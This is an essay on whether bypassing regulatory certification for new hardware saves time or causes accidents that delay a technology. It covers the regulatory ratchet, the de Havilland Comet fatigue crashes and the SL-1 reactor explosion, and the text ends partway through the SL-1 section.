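# Accidents with rushed new hardware, and whether skipping certification would slow AI-driven industry

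## How new hardware gets approved, and how accidents change the rules

Before a company can sell an airliner or switch on a power reactor, a regulator, meaning a government agency with the power to refuse, must examine the design and decide whether it is safe enough to use. This approval is called certification. It takes time, which a maker can save through a bypass, which means putting the hardware into use without the usual approval, with a shortened one, or with the maker's own engineers doing the regulator's checking.

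If AI brings new machines faster than regulators can examine them, as forecasts of an AI-driven industrial boom suppose, more makers will want to skip approval. Doing so could save time, or it could cause accidents that delay the technology for longer than approval would have. Suppose that approval takes two years and that a serious accident sets a technology back by ten. Skipping approval then saves time on average as long as it raises the chance of such an accident by less than 20 percentage points. Real cases are messier than these invented numbers, partly because only one maker gets the time saved, while an accident can set back every firm in the industry, including those that did all their checks.

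### What a regulator checks

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, which approves a design and covers every aircraft built to it. Any design flaw the regulator missed is therefore in every one of them, and after a crash the regulator may have to ground the whole fleet. The United States, by contrast, at first licensed nuclear reactors one plant at a time.

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses US reactors, describes officials who feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop commercial nuclear power first. A shortage of electricity had little to do with the decision. Congress gave licensing to an older agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had to promote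 nuclear power and run the weapons programme.

A utility needed two approvals from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), one to build a reactor and one to operate it. The utility first submitted a safety analysis of the proposed plant, and the AEC issued a construction permit if it found the analysis acceptable. Once the plant was built, the AEC checked whether it fully met the safety requirements before issuing a licence to load fuel and begin operation. AEC staff reviewed the site, the construction specifications, a detailed operating plan and the safety features. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, made an independent review, and the AEC's commissioners weighed both sets of advice before deciding.

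To get its construction permit, the utility had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public, but it did not need a final design. AEC staff could hardly have asked for more, because nobody yet knew how radiation would change reactor materials, how long steel would last under stress inside a reactor, or how water would react with uranium. They could not write universal standards, so they judged each application on its own. Officials conceded that letting construction start before settling every safety question was open to dispute, but they allowed it because the government wanted reactors quickly. This saved time at the start but pushed some of the risk towards the end, when the AEC might order changes to a half-built plant.

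The agency's two roles soon conflicted. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor (a type that makes more fuel than it burns) at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite the advisory committee's reservations, and a bitter quarrel with its congressional overseers followed.

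AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock report that others who shared his worry also saw that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back by many years. Today's dispute over bypassing certification is about the same two risks.

### The regulatory ratchet

The regulatory ratchet is a pattern in which rules tighten after accidents and seldom loosen again, named after a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Two books of the 1980s applied the image to government. One is Bardach and Kagan's *Going by the book* (1982), a study of unreasonable regulation. In the 2002 edition, its seventh chapter is titled "The Regulatory Ratchet". Legal scholars were soon arguing over the book in review essays such as *The Politics of "Regulatory Unreasonableness"* (1983).

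In the other, broader book, *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs tried to explain why the US government grew in spurts. He argued that crises, mainly wars and depressions, brought new government powers, and that some of these lapsed when each crisis passed, but rarely all. His publisher, the Independent Institute, says that by conventional measures the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Hall and Yonk, who introduced a symposium on the book, think scholars have still not made full use of Higgs's model.

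Tyler Cowen, also an economist, doubts that crises explain so much of the growth of government. In a passage that Econlib (2014) quotes, he points to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, had a mild depression in the 1930s and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Rules that tightened after an accident might likewise have tightened without it.

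American drug law shows how hard it is to tell whether an accident caused a rule. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress made drug makers obtain approval before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had maimed thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also made them prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had put the effectiveness requirement into a bill in 1961, before the scandal reached American newspapers. The requirement had nothing to do with birth defects, but the disaster gave him the votes to pass it.

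In a passage that Econlib (2010) reprinted, the economist Robin Hanson argued that if a government tightens its rules after each big mistake and never loosens them after a long quiet spell, the rules can only get stricter. Since people make big mistakes every so often, he concluded that anyone content with this habit might as well impose the strictest rules now, because the habit will eventually lead to them.

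The usual explanation for this behavior is that officials fear blame. They can expect hearings and bad press if they approve a machine that later kills people, but if they delay a good machine for three years, nobody can identify the people harmed. A former official of the US Food and Drug Administration recalled that in the early 1980s his team was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one man's memory of one review, but the motive probably isn't rare.

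Rules also acquire defenders. *The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee 2019), a law professor's attack on American health-care regulation, lists as defenders the people who benefit from a rule, the lawyers and advisers who help them claim the benefit, the firms that profit from supplying it, and the regulators who wrote the rule. The losses are spread thinly over many people, few of whom trace them back to the rule. Lee argues that when a rule causes new problems, it is easier to win support for another rule than for repeal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* adds businesses that have already adapted to a rule and would rather the agency not reopen it.

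Lee's account fits health insurance better than it fits machines. A few reactor makers and utilities are the first to pay for a stricter reactor rule, and they notice at once and can afford lobbyists. In *Regulation and Regulatory Processes*, a survey of research on how governments regulate, Coglianese and Kagan (2007) expect the opposite result in that situation, because firms are likely to get more of what they want when a few of them carry the cost and millions of people share the benefit. So a ratchet in hardware can happen only if the industry has some reason to put up with it.

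Coglianese and Kagan cite research in which established firms gain from regulation because it keeps out cheaper or newer rivals. Governments often exempt existing plants from a new standard and apply it in full to newcomers, which the Brookings economist Robert Crandall called "new source bias". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* gives the example of coal, where producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal helped to shape environmental standards that shut out cleaner competitors. A company with an approved reactor or airliner could benefit from a tougher approval process, since its would-be rivals would have to go through it and could face higher entry costs.

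Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, report that US regulation grew over fifty years by virtually any measure, far outpacing what they call regulatory erosion. They also argue that this accumulation is itself harmful, because even if each rule is sensible, the rules interact and full compliance gets harder as they multiply. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, counted over 170,000 pages in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2012 and blamed the political habit of reacting to major events. The page count can't show whether that explanation is right, because it combines rules on subjects as different as reactors and accounting, and doesn't separate pages that followed an accident from those that would have been written anyway.

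There are counter-examples too. The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* accepts Hanson's logic but denies that the world works that way: industries lobby to weaken rules, administrations enforce them loosely, and technology changes until old rules no longer apply to anything. Finance before the 2008 crisis is the obvious example. Coglianese and Kagan note that oil spills and industrial accidents do not automatically produce new rules, and that the US deregulated major industries in the 1970s and 1980s against the wishes of the firms that regulation had sheltered. The deregulation example is weaker evidence here than it seems, because Congress freed airline fares and routes in 1978 but left the safety approval of aircraft in place. Over the same decades, rules on worker safety, consumer protection and the environment multiplied. One explanation Coglianese and Kagan offer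 is that richer and better-educated publics tolerate less risk. If they are right, safety rules would gradually tighten even in a country that had no accidents.

### Four ways an accident slows a technology

"Backlash" is a loose word for several kinds of delay, which have different causes and fall on different people.

A stoppage is the period after an accident when a machine or fleet is not allowed to operate. Aviation calls it a grounding, and spaceflight calls it a stand-down. It has clear start and end dates, so it is the easiest delay to measure and tends to dominate accounts of an accident's consequences. Stoppages do the most harm to mature fleets, because many machines sit idle, whereas a company with three prototypes loses the use of only three.

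The effects of stricter rules for new designs come later and are less visible. The next reactor or airliner takes longer to approve, costs more, or is never built because the new requirements lead investors to put their money elsewhere. Measuring this delay means guessing how many machines companies would have built under the old rules, and people who disagree about regulation tend to guess differently.

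A backfit is a change that a regulator requires in hardware already built or approved. Backfits are most disruptive during construction, when workers have to tear out finished pipes and walls, engineers have to redo their drawings, and the owner pays interest on a plant that earns nothing. The two-step licence of 1954 allowed for many backfits during construction, since the AEC issued construction permits while safety questions were still open.

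Accidents can also reduce demand and, at the extreme, lead to a ban. Passengers book other aircraft, utilities cancel orders, or a parliament votes for a phaseout, a legal commitment to close all plants of one kind by set dates. Engineers can end a stoppage by fixing the fault, and they can usually satisfy a backfit order by spending enough money, but customers may stay away even after a repair.

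Telling these apart matters because they can hide one another, and because other things slow a technology too. If utilities were already cancelling reactors before an accident because electricity demand had fallen or interest rates had risen, the stricter rules that followed will seem to have caused a decline that had already begun.

### What counts as rushed

Almost any machine that fails looks rushed afterwards, because someone wanted it sooner and an inquiry can find a test that would have caught the fault. A useful definition would count a machine as rushed only if the people responsible knowingly skipped or shortened a check to meet a deadline.

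An accident counts here only if someone skipped or shortened a check that was known at the time in order to meet a date, such as a launch window, a rival's delivery schedule or a political deadline. This excludes failures that nobody understood until they happened, and accidents where engineers carried out the check in full but misread the result. It also excludes accidents caused by cost-cutting or carelessness, which can kill just as many people, because faster machine-building does not obviously make either of those problems worse.

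Rushing a machine is also different from bypassing certification. A maker can skip the regulator and still run every test it knows of, and a regulator can certify a machine whose maker cut corners to meet a deadline. The Lake Erie reactor is harder to classify. The AEC received an expert review that contained reservations and went ahead, at a time when members of Congress were pressing it for results. The project was not rushed if completing the review was enough, but it arguably was if the review also had to be able to stop the project.

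Some of the most famous accidents did not come from rushing new hardware into service. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had run for decades when a tsunami flooded the plant in 2011, and Concorde had carried passengers for 24 years when one crashed outside Paris in 2000. Both accidents did lasting harm to their technologies, but counting them as results of haste would overstate the evidence for certification's value. Even where haste seems clear, most of the evidence for it comes from inquiries, and investigators write their reports already knowing which check would have mattered.

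## The de Havilland Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry fare-paying passengers, entered service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), Britain's state-owned long-haul airline, on 2 May 1952. Less than two years later, three Comets had broken up in the air, killing 99 people, and the British government had withdrawn its approval of the aircraft. Lord Cohen, a judge assisted by three technical assessors, held a public inquiry into the last two losses. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) contains his findings.

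### From first design to first passengers

De Havilland built only military aircraft during the Second World War and needed a civil aircraft to sell afterwards. Its managers had experience with jet fighters and thought a jet airliner would put them ahead of other makers, so they chose to build one instead of another conventional propeller airliner. Design work began in September 1946. In January 1947 BOAC and the Ministry of Supply agreed to buy Comets without waiting for a prototype, which let the factory start preparing for production at once.

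The Comet prototype first flew on 27 July 1949. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes several companies competing to offer the first pressurised jet service. One rival, the Avro Jetliner, first flew two weeks after the Comet but never entered production. Even so, the Comet programme wasn't especially short. Five and a half years passed between the first design work and the first passengers, and BOAC spent the last of those years on proving flights and crew training.

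In Britain an aircraft needed a certificate of airworthiness before it could carry passengers. The Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation issued it on the advice of the Air Registration Board (ARB), a company that did the technical work for him. Airlines, manufacturers and insurers each supplied four of the ARB's eighteen members. ARB staff wrote the design requirements but left most of the detailed inspection to the manufacturers' own inspectors, whom they supervised. The ARB trusted some firms, including de Havilland, to certify their own compliance. Letting the maker do some of the regulator's checking was a mild form of bypass, but it was normal in Britain. The ARB allowed limited test flying at first and cleared the Comet for full certificates early in 1952.

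### Why a pressurised cabin wears out

Jet engines burned so much fuel at low altitude that the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and its structure had to be as light as possible. People can't breathe properly at that height, so the cabin held air at a higher pressure than the air outside. The difference, which engineers write as P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual.

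This pressure stretched the cabin's thin aluminium skin on every climb, and the skin relaxed on every descent. Metal can break under a load it would easily bear once if the load is repeated often enough, which engineers call fatigue. In a cabin, fatigue starts where the stress is highest. The skin around a window has to carry the load that the missing metal would have carried, and the stress is greatest at tight corners. A bolt hole or a small flaw near a corner raises it further. After enough flights, a crack forms there and grows a little with each further flight. It may be too short to notice for a long time, but eventually the metal ahead of it can no longer carry the load and the skin tears open all at once.

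This takes fewer flights when the stress is higher. The compressed air inside makes the tear violent. The court estimated that a pressurized Comet cabin would release as much energy as a 500-pound bomb if it burst.

Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century, and between 1949 and 1951 they learned that gusts could wear out an airliner's wings unexpectedly early, but they hadn't yet applied the lesson to cabins. British rules required a cabin to hold one and a third times P without permanent damage, and to be designed so that its material would not reach its breaking strength below 2P. De Havilland designed for 2.5P and tested to 2P. Both the company and the ARB believed that a cabin able to survive 2P undamaged would never fail from fatigue at P.

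De Havilland built two sections of cabin to test. It pressurised the front one about 30 times to between one and two times the normal working pressure, then another 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure. The court noted that de Havilland intended these to test the cabin as a pressure vessel, not to measure fatigue.

Opinion began to change around mid-1952, when Comets were already carrying passengers. In October, a committee drafting rules for military transports, whose members included de Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, proposed 10,000 repeated pressurisations. In June 1953 the ARB proposed 15,000 for civil aircraft, at a pressure somewhat above P. The extra pressure allowed for scatter, the variation in fatigue life between structures built to the same drawings.

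De Havilland responded in July 1953 by pressurising the front test section some 16,000 more times, at roughly P. The skin failed at the corner of a window after 18,000 pressurisations in all. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had yet made more than about 800, so it concluded that the cabin was safe by a wide margin.

### Calcutta, Elba and Naples

By then de Havilland had lost a Comet in passenger service. On 2 May 1953, exactly a year after the first passenger flight, one broke up in a violent thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian court reported 24 days later that either the gusts or the pilot's handling had overstressed the airframe. It also recommended examining the wreckage more closely to find which part had failed first. Lord Cohen later saw no good reason to doubt the court's finding, and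 the storm remains the official cause.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet left Rome for London in good weather. It was climbing through about 27,000 feet when a radio message from its captain stopped mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC stopped its passenger flights the next day, but the minister didn't revoke the certificates.

Charles Abell, a senior BOAC engineer, chaired a committee of airline, maker and ARB staff that considered several possible causes: vibration of the control surfaces, a failure in the flying controls, engine fire, fatigue in the wings and a burst cabin. They took wing fatigue seriously because cracks had just appeared in a prototype's wing under test, but de Havilland's engineers thought the 18,000 pressurisations had removed any doubt about the cabin. The committee judged fire the most likely cause and recommended many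 modifications, including steel plate around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke loose.

The ARB saw no reason to keep the Comet out of service once the modifications were complete. The minister also consulted the Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, whose chairman replied on 5 March that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba accident and that the board couldn't rule out a cause common to Elba and Calcutta. He nevertheless recommended a return to normal service because "everything humanly possible" had been done. Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March, after a ten-week stoppage.

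On 8 April another Comet, chartered by South African Airways, left Rome for Cairo. It broke up near Naples as it neared the top of its climb, killing all 21 people aboard. BOAC immediately stopped its Comet flights, and by 12 April the minister had withdrawn the certificate from every Comet.

The decision to resume flights looks worse given the state of the salvage. The Royal Navy was still raising wreckage off Elba, using underwater television cameras for the first time in such a search. The four engines reached de Havilland's engine company on 21 March, two days before passengers flew again, and the committee had chosen its modifications before anyone examined them. The examination found no engine failure that could have caused the crash, and the court concluded that the fire had started after the aircraft broke up. Waiting a few more weeks would probably have weakened the committee's favoured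 theory.

It's less certain that waiting would have led anyone to suspect the cabin. The piece of skin that held the first fracture wasn't recovered until August, and in March officials expected to recover much less wreckage than they eventually did. After Naples, investigators turned to the cabin mainly because two aircraft had broken up at a similar stage of flight and the modifications seemed to have ruled out most other causes.

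### The Farnborough tank and the misleading test

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April the centre's director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole cabin by repeated loading. His staff enclosed the cabin of Comet G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, in a tank of water. They filled the cabin with water too and pumped in more to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would be mild enough to leave evidence of where it began. The water outside supported the weight of the water inside. Each cycle reproduced one flight, with jacks bending the wings to imitate gusts, and about every 1,000 cycles the staff raised the pressure to one and a third times P.

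The cabin burst on 24 June, after 1,830 cycles in the tank, and the failure began at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Hall's staff then searched a wider area off Elba, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials. The roof had split from a corner of one of these windows, probably at a bolt hole where experts found signs of fatigue. Neither failure began at a passenger window, though the passenger windows had the same weakness. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, corrects the popular story that square passenger windows brought the aircraft down.

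| Cabin | Pressurisations | Highest pressure before the last run of cycles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | about 18,000 | 2P | Skin failed at a window corner |
| G-ALYU, in the Farnborough tank | 3,060 (1,230 in flight, 1,830 in the tank) | 1.33P | Burst at an escape-hatch window |
| Elba aircraft | 1,290 | 1.33P | Burst in flight at a roof window |
| Naples aircraft | 900 | 1.33P | Broke up in flight, cause unproven |

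The test section lasted almost six times as long as the cabin in the tank and fourteen times as long as the Elba aircraft, probably mainly because de Havilland had pressurised it to 2P before the fatigue test. At 2P the metal at the window corners stretched permanently, which engineers call cold-working, while the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched corners. Ordinary cabin pressure then had to undo this squeeze before it could pull the corners apart, so the peak stress on each cycle was lower than in a new aircraft. No Comet in service had been pressurised beyond 1.33P, so none had the same protection.

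De Havilland had also closed off the cut end of the test section with a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, which changed the stresses around them by an unknown amount. The assessors couldn't say whether this had made the section stronger or weaker.

De Havilland and Farnborough disagreed at first about how high the stress was. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches of skin. Farnborough's measurements on G-ALYU implied about 43,000 at the edge, in metal that broke at about 65,000. De Havilland objected that its test to 2P would then have produced 86,000 at the edge, which should have broken the section. The assessors answered that the metal had stretched instead, which relieved the stress, and this was also why the section lasted so long in the later test.

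Variation in fatigue life between identical cabins explains much of the remaining difference between the tank result and the two crashes. At such high stress, the assessors expected the strongest of many identical cabins to last at least nine times as long as the weakest. The three aircraft failed at 900, 1,290 and 3,060 pressurisations, a range of just over three to one. Walter Tye, the ARB's chief technical officer, still doubted that two aircraft would fail so early if the average life was 3,000 flights, but he couldn't name another cause that Farnborough had overlooked. The court accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba. For Naples, where the water was too deep to salvage much, it said only that the same cause was "at least possible".

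### Whom the court blamed

The court blamed nobody. It held that de Havilland had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice and had gone beyond what the rules required in its strength tests. It also cleared those who had allowed flights to resume in March, because neither Britain nor other countries normally grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident.

Its treatment of Harper is harder to accept fully. The FAA's case study lists among de Havilland's mistakes an assumption that the 2P test wouldn't affect the fatigue result. But Harper told the inquiry he had known the earlier overloading might lengthen the section's life, and had thought the margin big enough to cover it. The margin did look huge. Dividing 18,000 flights by nine, as a crude allowance for scatter, still gives 2,000, more than twice what any Comet had flown by July 1953. However, he hadn't measured how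 much the overloading had lengthened the section's life, which testing a second, unused section would have shown.

The original approval in 1952 was not rushed in the sense used here. De Havilland wanted to be first, but almost nobody thought the missing test was necessary. The return to service in March 1954 comes closer to being rushed, because officials knew they had not found the cause of the earlier crash. BOAC had an obvious commercial interest in flying its idle fleet, but the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report records no deadline that forced the decision.

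The court also left the approval system largely unchanged. Critics had suggested making aircraft factory inspectors answer to the ARB instead of the manufacturer. Lord Cohen rejected this because, he said, the manufacturer must be responsible for the quality of its product, and a second set of inspectors would add expense without adding safety. Poor inspection hadn't caused the accidents, so his answer was reasonable for this case.

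### The new fatigue rules

Hall told the inquiry that he would now advise makers to sacrifice one complete aircraft of every new design to fatigue testing, as the Press reported in *Return of Comets* (1954). The ARB had reached a similar view before the hearings ended, saying in November 1954 that it would want at least two airframes of each prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests.

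In February 1955 the minister told the House of Commons that the government accepted all the court's recommendations. Hansard (1955), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows him agreeing that pressurised aircraft would in general need a tank test like the one at Farnborough. An MP asked what would happen to foreign aircraft whose makers hadn't done one, but the minister called that a different question and didn't answer.

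The written British rule, which the FAA quotes in its case study, followed on 1 July 1956. It required makers to run the fatigue test on a whole cabin that had not already gone through a strength test. Both conditions correct what de Havilland did in 1953, when it ran the test on part of a cabin that it had already overloaded.

The Comet was a safe-life design, meaning that its makers estimated how long the structure would last and planned to repair or replace parts before then. This works only if the estimate is right. American regulators approached fatigue differently, setting a strength requirement for fail-safe designs, which have other parts that can take over the load when one breaks and features that stop a crack from spreading. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Airplane Airworthiness* (1956), an amendment to the US rules, took effect on 13 March 1956. Its fail-safe section, 4b.270, required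 a structure with one broken load path to carry 92% of the largest load expected in service. This figure is 80% of that load, multiplied by 1.15 to allow for the sudden shock of the break.

The Comet probably influenced this rule, but the Board made the amendment as part of its annual review, not as an emergency measure. The amendment also changed how makers could measure stalling speeds. According to the FAA, Boeing and other makers at the time were designing their pressurised aircraft to be fail-safe, so the new section may partly have put existing practice into law.

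Fatigue rules continued to tighten. In 1977 a Boeing 707, a fail-safe design, lost its right horizontal stabiliser to metal fatigue while landing. Regulators later moved to damage tolerance, which requires a maker to show that a cracked structure will stay safe until the next inspection is due to find the crack. By 1998, US rules allowed a safe-life evaluation only where damage tolerance was impractical, and the government was tightening the damage-tolerance requirements after further fatigue failures (Federal Register, 1998). It looks as if the rules only ever get stricter, but each change responded to a failure that the previous rules had not prevented.

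### What the accidents cost Britain

The Comet 1 never returned to airline service. Hall had said that the type needed only slight alterations, mainly a thicker skin and some strengthening, but the minister found that modifying the existing aircraft would take extensive and costly work. Thickening the skin is a small change to a design but requires major rebuilding of a finished airliner. The Comet 2 went only to the military. De Havilland based the Comet 4 on the larger Comet 3, and BOAC opened the first transatlantic jet service with it on 4 October 1958, four and a half years after the Naples crash.

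The Boeing 707 began scheduled Atlantic flights on 26 October, 22 days after the Comet 4. De Havilland built 77 Comet 4s, while Boeing built more than 800 of its 707s.

The accidents explain fairly well why the Comet lost its lead. In early 1955 BOAC still had 12 Comet 2s and five Comet 3s on order, and without the crashes some would probably have been flying years before the 707. The accidents explain less about why the 707 sold better. Its prototype flew in July 1954, three months after Naples, so Boeing had clearly committed to it before the Comet was grounded. The 707 also carried roughly twice as many passengers as the Comet 4, which made it cheaper to run per seat on busy routes. Both were on sale in 1958, and most airlines chose the 707. Four more years of Comet sales might have paid for a larger British successor, but there is no way to know whether de Havilland would have built it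 in time.

Jet travel as a whole suffered much less. The Soviet Union put its Tu-104 jet into airline service in 1956, and within a few years of 1958 jets had taken over most long-distance routes, under stricter fatigue rules than the Comet had faced. De Havilland also shared what it had learned with other manufacturers, so its rivals could learn from the accidents without bearing the losses. *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* (Walker, 1956), by the head of Farnborough's structures department, set out the test methods for the rest of the industry.

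The missing test would have delayed the Comet far less than the crashes did. Farnborough needed only 67 days from Hall's decision to the burst cabin in the tank. It had a government's resources and a national emergency to speed it up, so a company working alone in 1951 would have taken longer, and it would then have had to redesign the windows and skin. De Havilland also used some of the four and a half years to develop a larger aircraft, so not all of that time went to repairs. Even so, a year's delay before the first passenger flight would have been much shorter than the delay the crashes caused. But the certification rules of 1952 didn't require the test, so de Havilland could follow them in full and still miss the fault.

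## The SL-1 reactor explosion and the US Army's small reactors

A regulator followed the Comet through its working life. But SL-1, a small reactor that the Atomic Energy Commission built for the Army in Idaho, passed one design review in 1958, and no regulator had to review it again. It exploded on 3 January 1961 and killed its three operators. This is the only reactor accident in the United States that has killed people immediately.

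### A power plant for the Arctic

From 1953 the United States ran a chain of radar stations around the Arctic to watch for Soviet bombers. The Army shipped diesel fuel to each one, which was costly and sometimes dangerous. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024), the Army wanted a nuclear plant that aircraft or trucks could carry in three or four pieces. Soldiers would assemble it in a few hours, and it would run for at least three years on one load of fuel.

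The Department of Defense asked the AEC for a prototype in September 1955, and the AEC assigned the design work to Argonne National Laboratory, one of its research centres. Argonne chose a boiling-water reactor, in which steam from the core drives the turbine directly, because this saved the weight of a second water circuit. The reactor, Stationary Low-Power Reactor Number One, produced 3 megawatts of heat and about 200 kilowatts of electricity. It first reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in August 1958.

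The reactor stood at the AEC's remote testing station in the Idaho desert. Its steel building was not a containment, a sealed structure strong enough to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Tardiff (1962), in *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*, notes that the builders used gravel as shielding because the Army could find gravel at the remote sites it had in mind.

One design choice did come from hurry. A new core holds more fuel than it needs, so designers add boron, which absorbs neutrons and burns away as the fuel does. Argonne had planned to mix the boron into the fuel, but the fuel proved hard to develop. To get it sooner, the designers left the boron out and had thin boron strips welded to the sides of the fuel assemblies.

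### One review, then none

SL-1 needed neither a construction permit nor an operating licence, because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned it. The AEC's licensing staff and its outside advisory committee still reviewed the design in February 1958, and both approved it for up to 3 megawatts. Neither had any further duty to check it, according to the investigating board's report, *SL-1 Accident* (AEC, 1961).

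The AEC's Idaho office managed the reactor and had to request another review if anyone proposed a significant change. In late 1960 it refused a proposal to run the reactor at 8.5 megawatts but allowed 4.7, more than 50% above the approved level, because it judged that increase insignificant. Its staff visited often, but their periodic safety visits did not cover the reactor's nuclear operation.

Combustion Engineering, a private company, took over operation of SL-1 in February 1959, and its safety committee reviewed the reactor only once, that month. Military crews worked the shifts. The company's project manager spent about half his time in Connecticut, and nobody from the company supervised routine work at night. The company wrote in *SL-1 Reactor Accident on January 3, 1961* (1961) that its approved budget did not pay for supervisors on every shift. In November 1960 the manager asked the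 AEC to confirm this arrangement in writing, but he had no answer by the time of the accident.

AEC and Army officials left the crews alone because soldiers would have to run these plants by themselves in the Arctic, and the officials wanted to see whether they could. But SL-1 was a prototype with growing faults, and its crews lacked the reactor physics training normally required of staff at such plants.

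### Failing strips and sticking rods

Inspectors noticed in 1959 that the boron strips were bowing between their welds. By August 1960 large parts of some strips were missing, and workers could hardly pull the central fuel assemblies out by hand. Because each removal knocked more material loose, a formal report recommended that the company stop inspecting the fuel and keep running the reactor. That advice also ended the most direct way of finding out how much boron was left.

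Losing boron reduced SL-1's shutdown margin, which measures how far a core is from sustaining a chain reaction when every control rod is in. Control rods absorb neutrons, and operators pull them out to start the reactor and drop them in to stop it. Combustion Engineering estimated that the margin fell from 3.4% to 2.1%. In November 1960 its staff put strips of cadmium, which also absorbs neutrons, into two unused rod slots, raising the margin to 2.9%. The company had an interest in showing that it had the reactor under control, and it admitted that its estimates of the lost boron were unreliable.

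The cadmium may also have made the control rods stick more often. The core now held more absorber and had to produce more power, so operators had to pull the rods further out than before, and witnesses told the board that the drives had less clearance there. Rods stuck in about 2.5% of drops during the reactor's first 22 months and in 13% between 18 November and 23 December.

When a rod failed its timed drop before a start-up, operators repeated the test. On 20 December the plant superintendent ordered every shift to move the rods through their full travel to keep them from sticking. Three days later the crew dropped the five rods to shut down for Christmas. Two did not move and a third fell half an inch and stuck, so the crew drove them in with the motors. Operators had logged such trouble for months, but the project manager testified that he had not known of any significant difficulty.

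Combustion Engineering was already designing a replacement core and new rod drives that would not require anyone to lift a rod by hand, but it kept the old ones running in the meantime.

### The night of 3 January 1961

Crews returned after Christmas to do maintenance before a restart planned for 4 January. They lowered the water in the reactor vessel by about two feet and took the rod drives off its lid. On 3 January the day shift inserted 44 cobalt wires to measure the neutrons in the core. The three men of the evening shift, one of them a trainee, then had to put the drives back. Someone had to lift each rod about three inches by hand so that its drive could grip it. The training procedure set a limit of four inches but did not explain why.

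The limit mattered because a chain reaction can grow quickly. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. A reactor is critical when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. More than 99% of the neutrons appear at once, and the rest come seconds later from the decaying fragments. A reactor normally depends on those late neutrons to stay critical, so its power changes slowly enough for people and machinery to respond.

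If someone removes too much absorber, the reactor becomes prompt critical, meaning it can sustain the reaction without the late neutrons. Each generation of neutrons then takes less than a thousandth of a second. Combustion Engineering's calculations considered a reactor 1.8% above critical, which leaves about 1.1% after subtracting the late neutrons' share. If a generation lasts a twenty-thousandth of a second, a typical figure for a small water-cooled core, power nearly triples every five thousandths of a second.

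In SL-1, raising the central rod alone could make the core prompt critical. The company calculated that, with the other rods fully in, the core would be critical with the central rod at 17.3 inches on its gauge and prompt critical at 19.5. A person lifting the rod at two feet per second would cover those 2.2 inches in about a tenth of a second.

At 9:01 in the evening the central rod came up much too far. General Electric engineers later took the reactor apart and found the rod jammed at a position matching a 20-inch withdrawal (*Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 Thru July 1962*). One of them later gave the withdrawal as 26¼ inches. The two figures may be measured from different points, since a disconnected rod rested almost four inches below the zero on its gauge.

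*Accident Consequences*, an article on the nuclear-energy blog Atomic Insights, estimates that power rose to nearly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rating, for about four thousandths of a second. The heat melted about a fifth of the fuel and turned the water around it to steam, which stopped the chain reaction but drove the water above it upwards. Because the crews had lowered the water level, this water had room to gather speed. It struck the lid at about 160 feet per second, producing a pressure of some 10,000 pounds per square inch. The whole vessel rose nine feet, hit the ceiling and dropped back into place.

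Two men died immediately and the third within about two hours. Rescuers faced radiation of up to about 1,000 roentgens an hour, and health physicists limited each trip inside to one minute. The building contained most of the radioactive material, although it was not designed to.

### Why did someone lift the rod?

The investigation board reported to the AEC in May 1961 that it could not be certain what had started the explosion and that nobody might ever know. In July 1962, General Electric's team concluded that only lifting the rod by hand fitted the evidence. The team had built a copy of the rod and asked men of different strengths to lift it, and most did so easily. The tests showed that a man could raise the rod fast enough, but did not explain why anyone would have done so.

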